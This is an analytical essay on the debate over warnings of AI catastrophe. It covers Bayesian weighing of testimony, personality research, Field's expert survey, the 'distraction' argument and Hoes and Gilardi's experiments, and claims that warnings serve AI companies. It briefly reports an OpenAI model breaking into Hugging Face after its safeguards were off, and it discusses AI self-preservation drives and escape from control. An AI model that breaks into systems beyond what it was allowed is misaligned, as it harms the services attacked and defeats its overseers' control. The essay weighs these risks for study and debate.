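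In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses when an idea's origin matters. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists have since tested it so thoroughly that the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky says that technical arguments, where they exist, "get priority" over psychoanalysis of the people involved, but he accepts that we should look at where an idea came from when there is no such clear-cut evidence. Nobody has clear-cut evidence about superintelligence, so by his rule it's reasonable to ask about the motives and habits of mind of people who warn about it, as long as we also examine their arguments.

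We can work out how much a person's word is worth by asking how likely they would be to say the same thing if it were false:

odds of danger afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the statement if the danger is real ÷ chance of the statement if it is not)

Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a planned AI system is dangerous, and an anxious researcher warns you about it. You think she would be 90 percent likely to warn you if the danger were real and 80 percent likely if it were not. Her warning raises your estimate only to 11 percent. If a calmer colleague would be just as likely to warn you of a real danger but only 20 percent likely to raise a false alarm, his warning would raise your estimate from 10 percent to 33 percent.

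Suppose an executive who owns a large share of the company tells you the system is safe. He would be 90 percent likely to say so if it were safe and 80 percent likely to say so if it were dangerous, because he would lose a fortune if the company canceled it. His assurance lowers your estimate of the chance that it is dangerous only from 10 percent to 9. The same assurance from an engineer who owns no shares, and who would be only 20 percent likely to call a dangerous system safe, would lower it to about 2 percent.

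People tell us more when they say something we didn't expect from them. If each of these people always either warns or reassures, a warning from the executive would raise your estimate from 10 percent to 18, and reassurance from the anxious researcher would lower it to about 5. Critics who think that warnings help to sell AI would give the executive's warning less weight. The number of people who agree can also mislead, because neither twenty anxious researchers who talk mostly to each other nor twenty shareholders form their opinions independently.

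All of this assumes that you have only the researcher's word. If she also gives you a test result you can check, you no longer need to ask how anxious she is.

### Personality and fear of AI

Psychologists have measured some of the traits that these explanations rely on. In online surveys of 367 adults in Germany and 879 in China (mostly undergraduates), people who scored higher on neuroticism tended to report more fear of AI. Judging from the significance levels, the correlation (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was weak, roughly 0.10 to 0.15 in the German group and similar in the Chinese group. Neuroticism therefore accounts for about 1 or 2 percent of the differences in fear between people.

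Even this small result is fragile. In Germany it lost statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of relationships they had tested, and in China it narrowly missed significance once they controlled for age, gender and other traits. They also measured fear of AI in general and did not ask anyone how likely a catastrophe was.

Another study came closer to the subject. It asked 325 people how plausible and how probable they found scenarios from Bostrom's work in which an AI deceives people. Among those who said they knew something about machine learning, the answers were correlated with the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. A critic could say this is because manipulative people suspect manipulation everywhere, but it could also be because people who understand manipulation are better at seeing it coming. We can't tell which from the correlation.

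About a third of Americans believe the world will end within their lifetime, and the psychologist Matthew Billet has studied how such beliefs affect reactions to global threats. According to PsyPost, he and his colleagues measured people's beliefs about the end of the world, then randomly assigned them to read about one of five types of risk, including technological risks such as unregulated AI. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, Billet concludes that the beliefs significantly influence how people interpret and respond to threats. But the researchers randomly assigned the risks, not the beliefs, so we can't be sure that the beliefs cause the responses. Someone might instead expect the world to end because they already think the threats are severe.

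*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) looks at the opposite tendency, a reluctance to face bad news about AI. It reports that this reluctance was roughly independent of people's general aversion to risk. This surprised the researchers, who had expected risk-averse people to be less reluctant.

We learn little from this research about the people who warn of AI catastrophe. There seems to be no adequate study comparing the personalities of AI researchers, or of people who warn for a living, with their estimates of p(doom). The evidence that neuroticism explains the public's fear of AI is weak, and there is essentially no evidence that it explains Hinton's or Yudkowsky's.

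### Field's survey of AI experts

Severin Field investigated whether experts disagree because of what they believe about AI and how much they know about the arguments. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the survey. Respondents rated how well they knew four machine-learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, and how much they agreed with nine statements.

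Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The two groups disagree about how AI will behave, and even a very nervous person has little reason to fear losing control of AI if she is sure that it is only a tool we can always turn off.

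The clusters are tendencies, and many people didn't fit neatly into either. Before the reading exercise, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20 percent must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it.

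Experts who knew more about AI safety were somewhat more concerned. Those who better understood instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which is stronger than the link between neuroticism and fear but still accounts for only about 5 percent of the differences in agreement. Experts were also asked about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only about 25 people knew this concept well or fairly well, and 15 percent of them believed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

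Most of the experts did not know these ideas well. About 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (According to the survey's abstract, 21 percent had heard of it, but in the results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The correlation doesn't establish that familiarity with AI safety leads to concern. Concern may instead lead to familiarity, since people already worried about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, and some make it their career. Safety researchers knew the terms and were far more worried than the other participants, and even a handful of them could strengthen the correlation in such a small sample. Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A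 skeptic could use this to argue that the warnings come from ignorance of engineering, but that argument would be as weak as the opposite one.

If unfamiliarity were the main cause, good explanations might change people's minds. Field tested this by randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings, one each by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Stuart Russell. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading.

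The experts became slightly more concerned after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field thinks this may show how firmly people hold their outlooks. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text if they divided evenly, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A text that takes less than five minutes to read is also a poor substitute for knowing a field. The result supports only the unsurprising conclusion that a short warning is unlikely to change many experts' minds immediately.

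### "Denialists" and "bad people"

People who warn about AI and AI enthusiasts also explain away their opponents. Yampolskiy titled a 2021 paper "AI Risk Denialism". Field took his classification of objections from that paper. He prefers the word "skepticism" but compares skepticism about AI risk with the skepticism about climate science that delayed policy.

The technologist Louis Rosenberg has applied the label to people who doubt that AI is still progressing quickly, which is a different question from whether it is dangerous. He thinks society is in denial, the first stage of grief, because people fear losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens objects that this confuses two things. Denialism means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming proof, whereas denial is a common reaction to unwelcome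 news. He calls the label "poisoning the well", because it prejudices readers against critics before they have heard the criticism. (Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design, but it would be a genetic fallacy to reject Stevens's point for that reason.)

His objection is even stronger when the subject is catastrophe. Denying that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would mean rejecting an established fact, but a high probability of extinction is a forecast, and 43 percent of Field's experts thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Smith suspects that people who warn of catastrophe have infant trauma, and Rosenberg suspects that the doubters are grieving, but neither diagnosis is evidence about what AI will do.

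Some critics attack character instead of mental health, and they may share the worry themselves. Michael Vassar was president of the organization that later became Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Liron Shapira, who interviewed him on the podcast *Doom Debates*, puts Vassar's p(doom) in the tens of percent by 2050. Yet Vassar called the people behind PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, "bad people". He claimed that everyone who calls for international cooperation on AI already knows "deep down" that they are dooming the world. Nobody can check what strangers know deep down, and many of them would say the opposite.

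People who resign in protest are easy targets for this kind of attack, because they offer their own conduct as part of the message. Sometimes their character is relevant. Most listeners had only Coxon's word for what his colleagues believed, so it was fair to ask whether he was honest. But nobody needs to trust him to examine the argument that a superintelligence might escape control.

Critics can also find an accusation to fit whatever a person does. They can call a researcher a hypocrite if he stays at a company he considers dangerous, and a self-promoter if he leaves. If they would have faulted either choice, we learn very little about him from their criticism, for the same reason that we learned very little about the AI system from the anxious researcher's warning.

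## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction argument is that warnings about extinction could draw regulators, researchers and the public away from dangers such as mass surveillance, disinformation and the effect of AI on workers. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, who work on AI at Google and at universities in Montreal, make this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They grant that most researchers who raise the alarm probably have "a sincere desire to mitigate AI-related risks in general".

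The worry that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms is older than ChatGPT. Some members of the 2009 AAAI panel wanted more attention to short-term challenges. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) also reports the worry from interviews. One interviewee, a scholar in the arts and humanities, said that stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean they are "where the greatest risk lies".

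This question became a public quarrel in June 2023, a few weeks after the statement on extinction, when the journal *Nature* published an editorial entitled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted by the philosopher Huw Price in *Big bang, low bar*, 2024). According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), they thought that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to build AI and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules.

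Richards and colleagues try to explain why people can't worry about everything. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders can't spend the same money on two problems. People also take cues from each other about what to attend to, so public discussion tends to settle on a few subjects. Calling extinction a "global priority", as the May 2023 statement did, means asking people to put it near the top of their list of concerns. Richards and colleagues point out that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, because an impact is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. They do not want research on AI catastrophe to stop, and they concede that talk of a rogue superintelligence at least gets policymakers to think about AI safety.

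They also claim that attention to extinction may weaken efforts against known harms, but that attention to known harms does not weaken efforts against extinction. Finite attention doesn't imply this difference, because a committee that spends its spring on facial recognition can't spend that time on anything else, including the control of advanced AI. The claim would be right if remedies for present harms also made catastrophe less likely while remedies for catastrophe did little about present harms, which depends on the remedies chosen.

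Marcus (2026) took up the argument in September, two days after Coxon resigned, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He agrees that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, and he defends Coxon against people who lied about his career. But he thinks "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse". Most of his case is about money and power, because he believes the warnings have enriched the leading AI companies. He addresses attention more directly in an essay from earlier in 2026, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, where he complains that "doomsday noise" has drowned out many calmer predictions. Four days after Marcus's September post, Ball (2026) made the charge in the title of his own piece, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

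### AI ethics and AI safety

A rivalry between two groups of researchers underlies this argument. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms from present systems, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and loss of privacy, while AI safety researchers mostly study how to keep control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. Häggström (2024) recalls in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two names meant nearly the same thing until he went to work on safety at OpenAI, and then learned that the groups "despise each other".

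Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathizes with AI safety, expected to find AI safety and AI ethics accusing each other of stealing attention, but almost all the demands that the other side step back came from AI ethics. Hinton, by contrast, has called the possible replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias, but he added that people need to confront bias urgently. This shows how the two groups treat each other more than which one is losing attention, since a group that already gets plenty of attention has no reason to complain.

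Researchers in AI ethics have other grievances. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) write in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that AI disproportionately harms marginalized communities, which also have little say in how companies design it or governments regulate it. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained in Scientific American in 2023 that "AI doomers" cite companies' junk science as evidence about all-powerful machines. Richards and colleagues noticed that leading figures in AI ethics had not signed either of that year's big statements. Richards and colleagues blamed both camps for the split and thought many people in AI ethics were too quick to dismiss progress in AI.

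Calling talk of catastrophe a "distraction" also implies that the attention it takes from present harms would have been better spent on them. Critics have to show this too, and Häggström thinks it depends largely on whether the existential risk is real. If the risk is "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker called it, there is a strong case for spending the time on something else. Richards and colleagues argue that extinction is very unlikely because AI relies on people for its electricity, chips and data centers, and people would have many chances to step in before that changed.

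However, the greater danger need not always get attention next. A legislature might reasonably give its next free week to deepfakes, even if extinction is the greater danger, because it has a clearer idea of what to ban. In the cost-benefit inequality for precautions, C should include the time legislators lose for other problems.

### The premises of the argument

Swoboda and colleagues set the distraction argument out in steps. It starts from the claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

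- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they advocate self-regulation.
- It leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

If the talk has these effects, the argument continues, then it distracts people from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would really take attention from present harms. (One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter.)

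Swoboda and colleagues find most of the causal links unsupported. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that warnings caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then made people more worried. Extra investment could also pay for work on present problems. Executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but they have long been prominent in policy debates about other industries too, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from current harms, but they deny that the lobbyists' influence comes from talk of extinction.

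Their evidence about companies and politicians is thinner. To show that companies attend to present harms, they cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called his company's inaccurate and biased AI images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But the images had already embarrassed Google, and a company can apologize for a present harm while telling legislators about future ones. For politicians, they cite California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. The veto shows what Newsom thought, but not that nobody was distracted, because legislators had already spent time passing the bill.

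The reconstruction also makes the distraction argument needlessly complicated. Richards and colleagues could give up all four effects and still argue that a newspaper has one front page, so a story about extinction pushes something else off it. Swoboda and colleagues answer this more briefly. They say one subject can gain attention without another losing it, and that thinking about catastrophe may lead people to consider other risks, since a catastrophe could come about in many ways. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. Their verdict that the claims are "largely unsupported" is fair, but the distraction claim may still be true, and it can be tested.

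### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of catastrophe draws individual readers' attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, and nobody took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

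Each experiment had four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as an existential threat. Another saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Across the three experiments, they judged how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

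The alarming headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both the first and the last experiment. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows what happened to those ratings among people who read the alarming headlines. The p-values are corrected for multiple tests, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

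| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Last | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Last | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Last | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Last | +0.11 | 0.67 |

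Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The exception is some evidence against the claim in the paper's title. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, a result that narrowly missed significance. Hoes and Gilardi report it and call the evidence on impact mixed. The last experiment is the better guide because it was larger and participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. In that experiment, the rating rose slightly. The uncorrected p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a real drop of 0.4 points is unlikely, but a drop of 0.1 is quite possible.

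Häggström describes an earlier experiment, by Friedrich (2023), in which people who had first heard about AI safety concerns were more willing to support action on problems in AI ethics. He considers the evidence inconclusive. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

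Her caution is justified, partly because someone can rate both kinds of risk a nine and then write to their representative about only one. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked about a petition, but they based their test of distraction on the separate ratings. Reading five headlines is also very different from living through months of news coverage.

Even if warnings about extinction don't distract anyone from present harms, they could be a poor use of campaigners' time. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign groups, argue that such messages have not produced lasting public engagement. They say concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who focus on extinction miss out on support that a different campaign would have won.

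### Legislatures, newsrooms and funders

Institutions have to prioritize among problems that survey participants can worry about equally. A legislator who cares as much about deepfakes as about extinction must still decide which hearing to hold first, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both. Talk of catastrophe could therefore push present harms down a parliament's agenda even if readers remain as worried about them as before.

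Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the speculative risks that, in their view, dominated the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. They reviewed 167 papers about the harms of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and sorted the harms into 14 categories. Many of the papers were about bias and discrimination. The review is good evidence that researchers had documented a wide range of harms, but it provides little evidence about what policymakers were paying attention to. To measure the gap, someone would also have to count which harms and risks policymakers discussed before and after the warnings of catastrophe.

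The summit is probably their best example. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to deal with the other harms. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar defense, noting that climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss or air pollution. This division of labor is sensible as long as somebody is dealing with the other harms.

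In late 2023, Erich Grunewald examined whether talk of extinction was drawing attention away from present harms, and both Häggström and Swoboda and colleagues rely on his findings. He compared attention and funding before and after extinction became big news that spring. Google searches for AI ethics rose, and several of its best-known advocates gained followers faster than before. Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Copyright may have been an exception. Searches for it rose too, but Grunewald's statistical model estimated that interest in existential risk had kept them somewhat lower than they would otherwise have been.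 He warned that the model probably left out other causes.

These figures make it hard to believe that attention to present harms collapsed in 2023. They are weaker evidence against distraction, because ChatGPT had raised interest in almost everything about AI. Suppose coverage of AI triples while the share about present harms falls from a half to a quarter. Coverage of present harms then rises by 50 percent, but it would have tripled if its share had stayed the same. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so even the August grants may have been too early to show an effect.

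There seems to be no comparable study for 2026. Marcus guesses that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, if not more. That is several times what the ten philanthropies promised, but it is evidence of distraction only if the donors would otherwise have funded work on present harms. Someone who gives because she fears extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention or kept the money.

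The evidence about newsrooms is anecdotal. Ball complains in Prospect that journalists ignore the industry's critics or put them in the "sceptics box". Coxon's resignation would allow a better test, because newsrooms had not planned for it. Anyone with a news archive could count stories about deepfakes, surveillance and biased software in the weeks before and after 8 September 2026. A clear fall would support the distraction argument. If the number held steady, the extra stories about extinction must have replaced something else, perhaps news unrelated to AI.

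### Can the same policy help with both?

Price asks *Nature*'s editors why we should not care about both kinds of risk. He says good regulation of AI has to deal with both, and that limited time and money are a reason to work on them together. He also cites Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument that decisions about a technology now can heavily constrain later ones. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article for *Time*, Brauner and Chan similarly argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

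Some remedies help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. Richards and colleagues, who don't think extinction should be a global priority, still support research on detecting AI systems that manipulate people, because it would be useful right away. They also expect everyone to agree that autonomous AI should have no part in the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Present harms may also make a later catastrophe more likely. Swoboda and colleagues discuss critics who expect any disaster to come slowly, as problems that AI already causes get worse. For example, if fake videos leave voters unable to agree on basic facts, governments will find it harder to agree on rules for more dangerous systems.

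Other remedies help with only one kind of risk. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that removing bias and toxic language from training data might do nothing about existential risk. Some remedies for one problem make another worse. Richards and colleagues argue this about limits on the open release of AI models.

When a company releases a model openly, anyone can download and run it. People who worry about catastrophe have good reason to want limits on the open release of very capable models, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The same limits would make it harder to turn an open image generator into a tool for deepfake pornography. But Richards and colleagues warn that such limits could also hinder efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. Researchers can test an open model for racial bias without asking its maker's permission, and a small company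 can build on one without depending on a larger rival.

Legislators could reduce this conflict by restricting only the most capable models and requiring companies to give independent researchers access to them. Smaller models would remain open, which would help competition. But people could still use them to make deepfakes, so the restriction would lose most of its benefit against that present harm. Newsom raised a similar problem when he vetoed the California bill, saying that it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialized ones that could be just as disruptive. A legislature that wanted to restrict the largest models and stop deepfakes would therefore probably need two laws, and time to pass both. California's legislature passed bills of both kinds in 2024.

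## Does the talk serve AI companies or speed the race?

Gary Marcus's main complaint about the warnings of September 2026 was that they had enriched the leading AI companies. People who agree with him may mean any of three things. Warnings may advertise AI by making it sound enormously powerful. They may persuade governments to pass rules that keep competitors out, which is a form of regulatory capture, where an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Or they may have sped up the race by leading worried people to build the technology themselves. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Sales are relevant to the first, the text of bills to the second, and the history of the AI laboratories to the third.

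A company can also profit from a true warning. Its interest is a good reason to check what its executives say, but rejecting the warning because of that interest alone is the genetic fallacy.

### Warnings as advertising

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilization. Such a machine, he suggests, could surely also handle routine tasks like answering email. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, but he thinks a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, and that it helps sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it to.

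Critics were making this argument in 2023, when Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* compared Sam Altman's warnings with the earlier alarm about disinformation on Facebook. That alarm made Facebook look good to advertisers, who would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. A warning can therefore help sell a product, but the argument is weak when applied to AI catastrophe because no customer wants an AI that escapes control.

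Some warnings sound like boasts. In 2019 OpenAI said that its model GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release, then released it anyway. The only result was that people became more curious about OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a few organizations access to Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* (in Romanian) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and offers you a shelter for $100 million. Altman competes with Anthropic and had given plenty of warnings himself, so his accusation needs checking too.

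Philip Ball believes Coxon and Hubinger gave their warnings in good faith, although he says alarmism might become a kind of salesmanship. His larger complaint, in Prospect, is that the public has let the AI industry set the terms of debate. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand.

Ball thinks the usual way of talking about AI also lets companies avoid blame. Many news reports said the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had "gone rogue". But he cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball is right that "rogue AI" makes a company sound like the victim of its own product. But a company failing to secure or monitor a powerful system is among the things that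 people who warn about AI fear, so blaming OpenAI doesn't make the danger smaller. The industry also didn't set the terms of the debate alone. Bostrom, Russell and Bengio made their case from universities, and Yudkowsky wants the companies to stop.

### How the companies have behaved

If the warnings were mainly marketing, executives would stress them to customers and investors, be calmer in private, warn about abilities that buyers want, and drop the subject once it threatened sales. If the warnings were sincere, executives would say much the same in private, keep saying it when it hurt them, and sometimes give up money or delay a product. Continuing to build AI fits either explanation, because a sincere executive may think a less careful company would otherwise develop more powerful AI first.

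AI commercials give Serazio's argument little support. He studied more than seventy of them, and the themes he found include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The companies apparently think customers want help with things like a book club or a eulogy. Anthropic is a partial exception. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a commercial from July about asking the "hard questions" about AI. That advertisement does contain a warning, though it may promote Anthropic's conscience more than its product's power.

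Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 is a better test. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus, the document describing the company to investors, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages on risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for Musk's SpaceX. But American companies have to disclose risks before they sell shares, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

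In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in its prospectus. He found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as normal as possible. If AI companies talked about extinction to attract investors, we would expect them to emphasize it most in a prospectus. But lawyers may have influenced the wording more than the founders' beliefs did, so this is only moderate evidence against the marketing explanation.

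The warnings didn't scare investors away. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they ended the first day 17 percent higher, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Serazio could take this as confirmation, but investors could also see that revenue in the first half of the year had risen 1,300 percent, to $16.3 billion. In Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, the investor Paul Kedrosky compares the shares to "the last plane out of Saigon", a last chance to make money before AI does something worse, such as taking the buyer's job. If he is right, fear helped to sell the shares, but it didn't have to be fear of extinction.

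We also can't infer from the share price whether investors believe the warnings. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (The Business Times, 2026) points out that shareholders will profit if the fears are overblown, and that nobody will be alive to regret buying if the fears are right. So someone who gave extinction a 30 percent chance could still sensibly buy.

The same is true of the seven founders. At the offer price their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion, or a little over 1 percent of what they owned. By keeping the rest, they showed that they expect the company to do well if humanity survives, but not how likely they think survival is. The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really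 the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* recalls that Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting your own investments. With so much money at stake, we should check both his alarming and his reassuring claims about AI.

OpenAI also held back a new model in September 2026 after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). This was worse advertising than calling GPT-2 or Mythos too powerful to release, because failing safety tests is not flattering. Altman also signaled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its own share sale while the risks were growing. Delaying a sale for this reason gives up money, at least for a while, as we would expect if the company's concern were sincere. By November, though, OpenAI was reportedly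 considering a listing in 2027, and technology shares had been falling, which is another good reason to wait.

Anthropic's founders promised caution and also gave up some control, though less than a 2023 Vox report suggests. *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported that they were handing control of the board to a group of experts who would benefit only modestly from the company's success. By thezvi's reading of the 2026 prospectus, the founders keep 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters, and together with employees they can overrule the trust that the experts run.

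Private behavior would be the best evidence of whether executives believe their warnings, since they have less reason to perform in private. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or power. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays the report and OpenAI's reply that its exercises cover many scenarios and treat none as inevitable. People who had invented the danger to sell software would have little need for such plans. But the plans concern a cyberattack and the political reaction to it, so they are not evidence that the executives privately expect extinction.

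The marketing explanation is weakest for people who leave AI companies. In *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’*, MacInnes quotes Coxon's written statement that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". The denial is weak evidence, because a marketer would say the same, but Coxon also left before his equity vested. Hinton gave up his job at Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that speaking out can lead to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. These rewards are a reason to check a whistleblower's story, but they do not help sell Anthropic's products.

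Big Technology also argues that the warnings would be terrible marketing, because they lead politicians to call for pauses just when the companies need to grow. Polling gives this some support. In an NBC exit poll at the November election, two-thirds of American voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But much of the hostility was toward data centers and their effect on electricity bills, so talk of extinction can't explain all of it.

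Serazio could concede most of this and still be right, because he says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". His claim is about buyers, so the sincerity of the people giving the warnings doesn't refute it. Researchers could test it by showing a warning about extinction to some business customers but not others, then asking both groups how much they would pay for the product. No one seems to have done such a study.

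### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also claimed that the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted by 404 Media). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies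 behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Sacks is right only if Anthropic sought regulation, the company exaggerated the danger to get it, and the rules hurt its competitors more than they hurt Anthropic.

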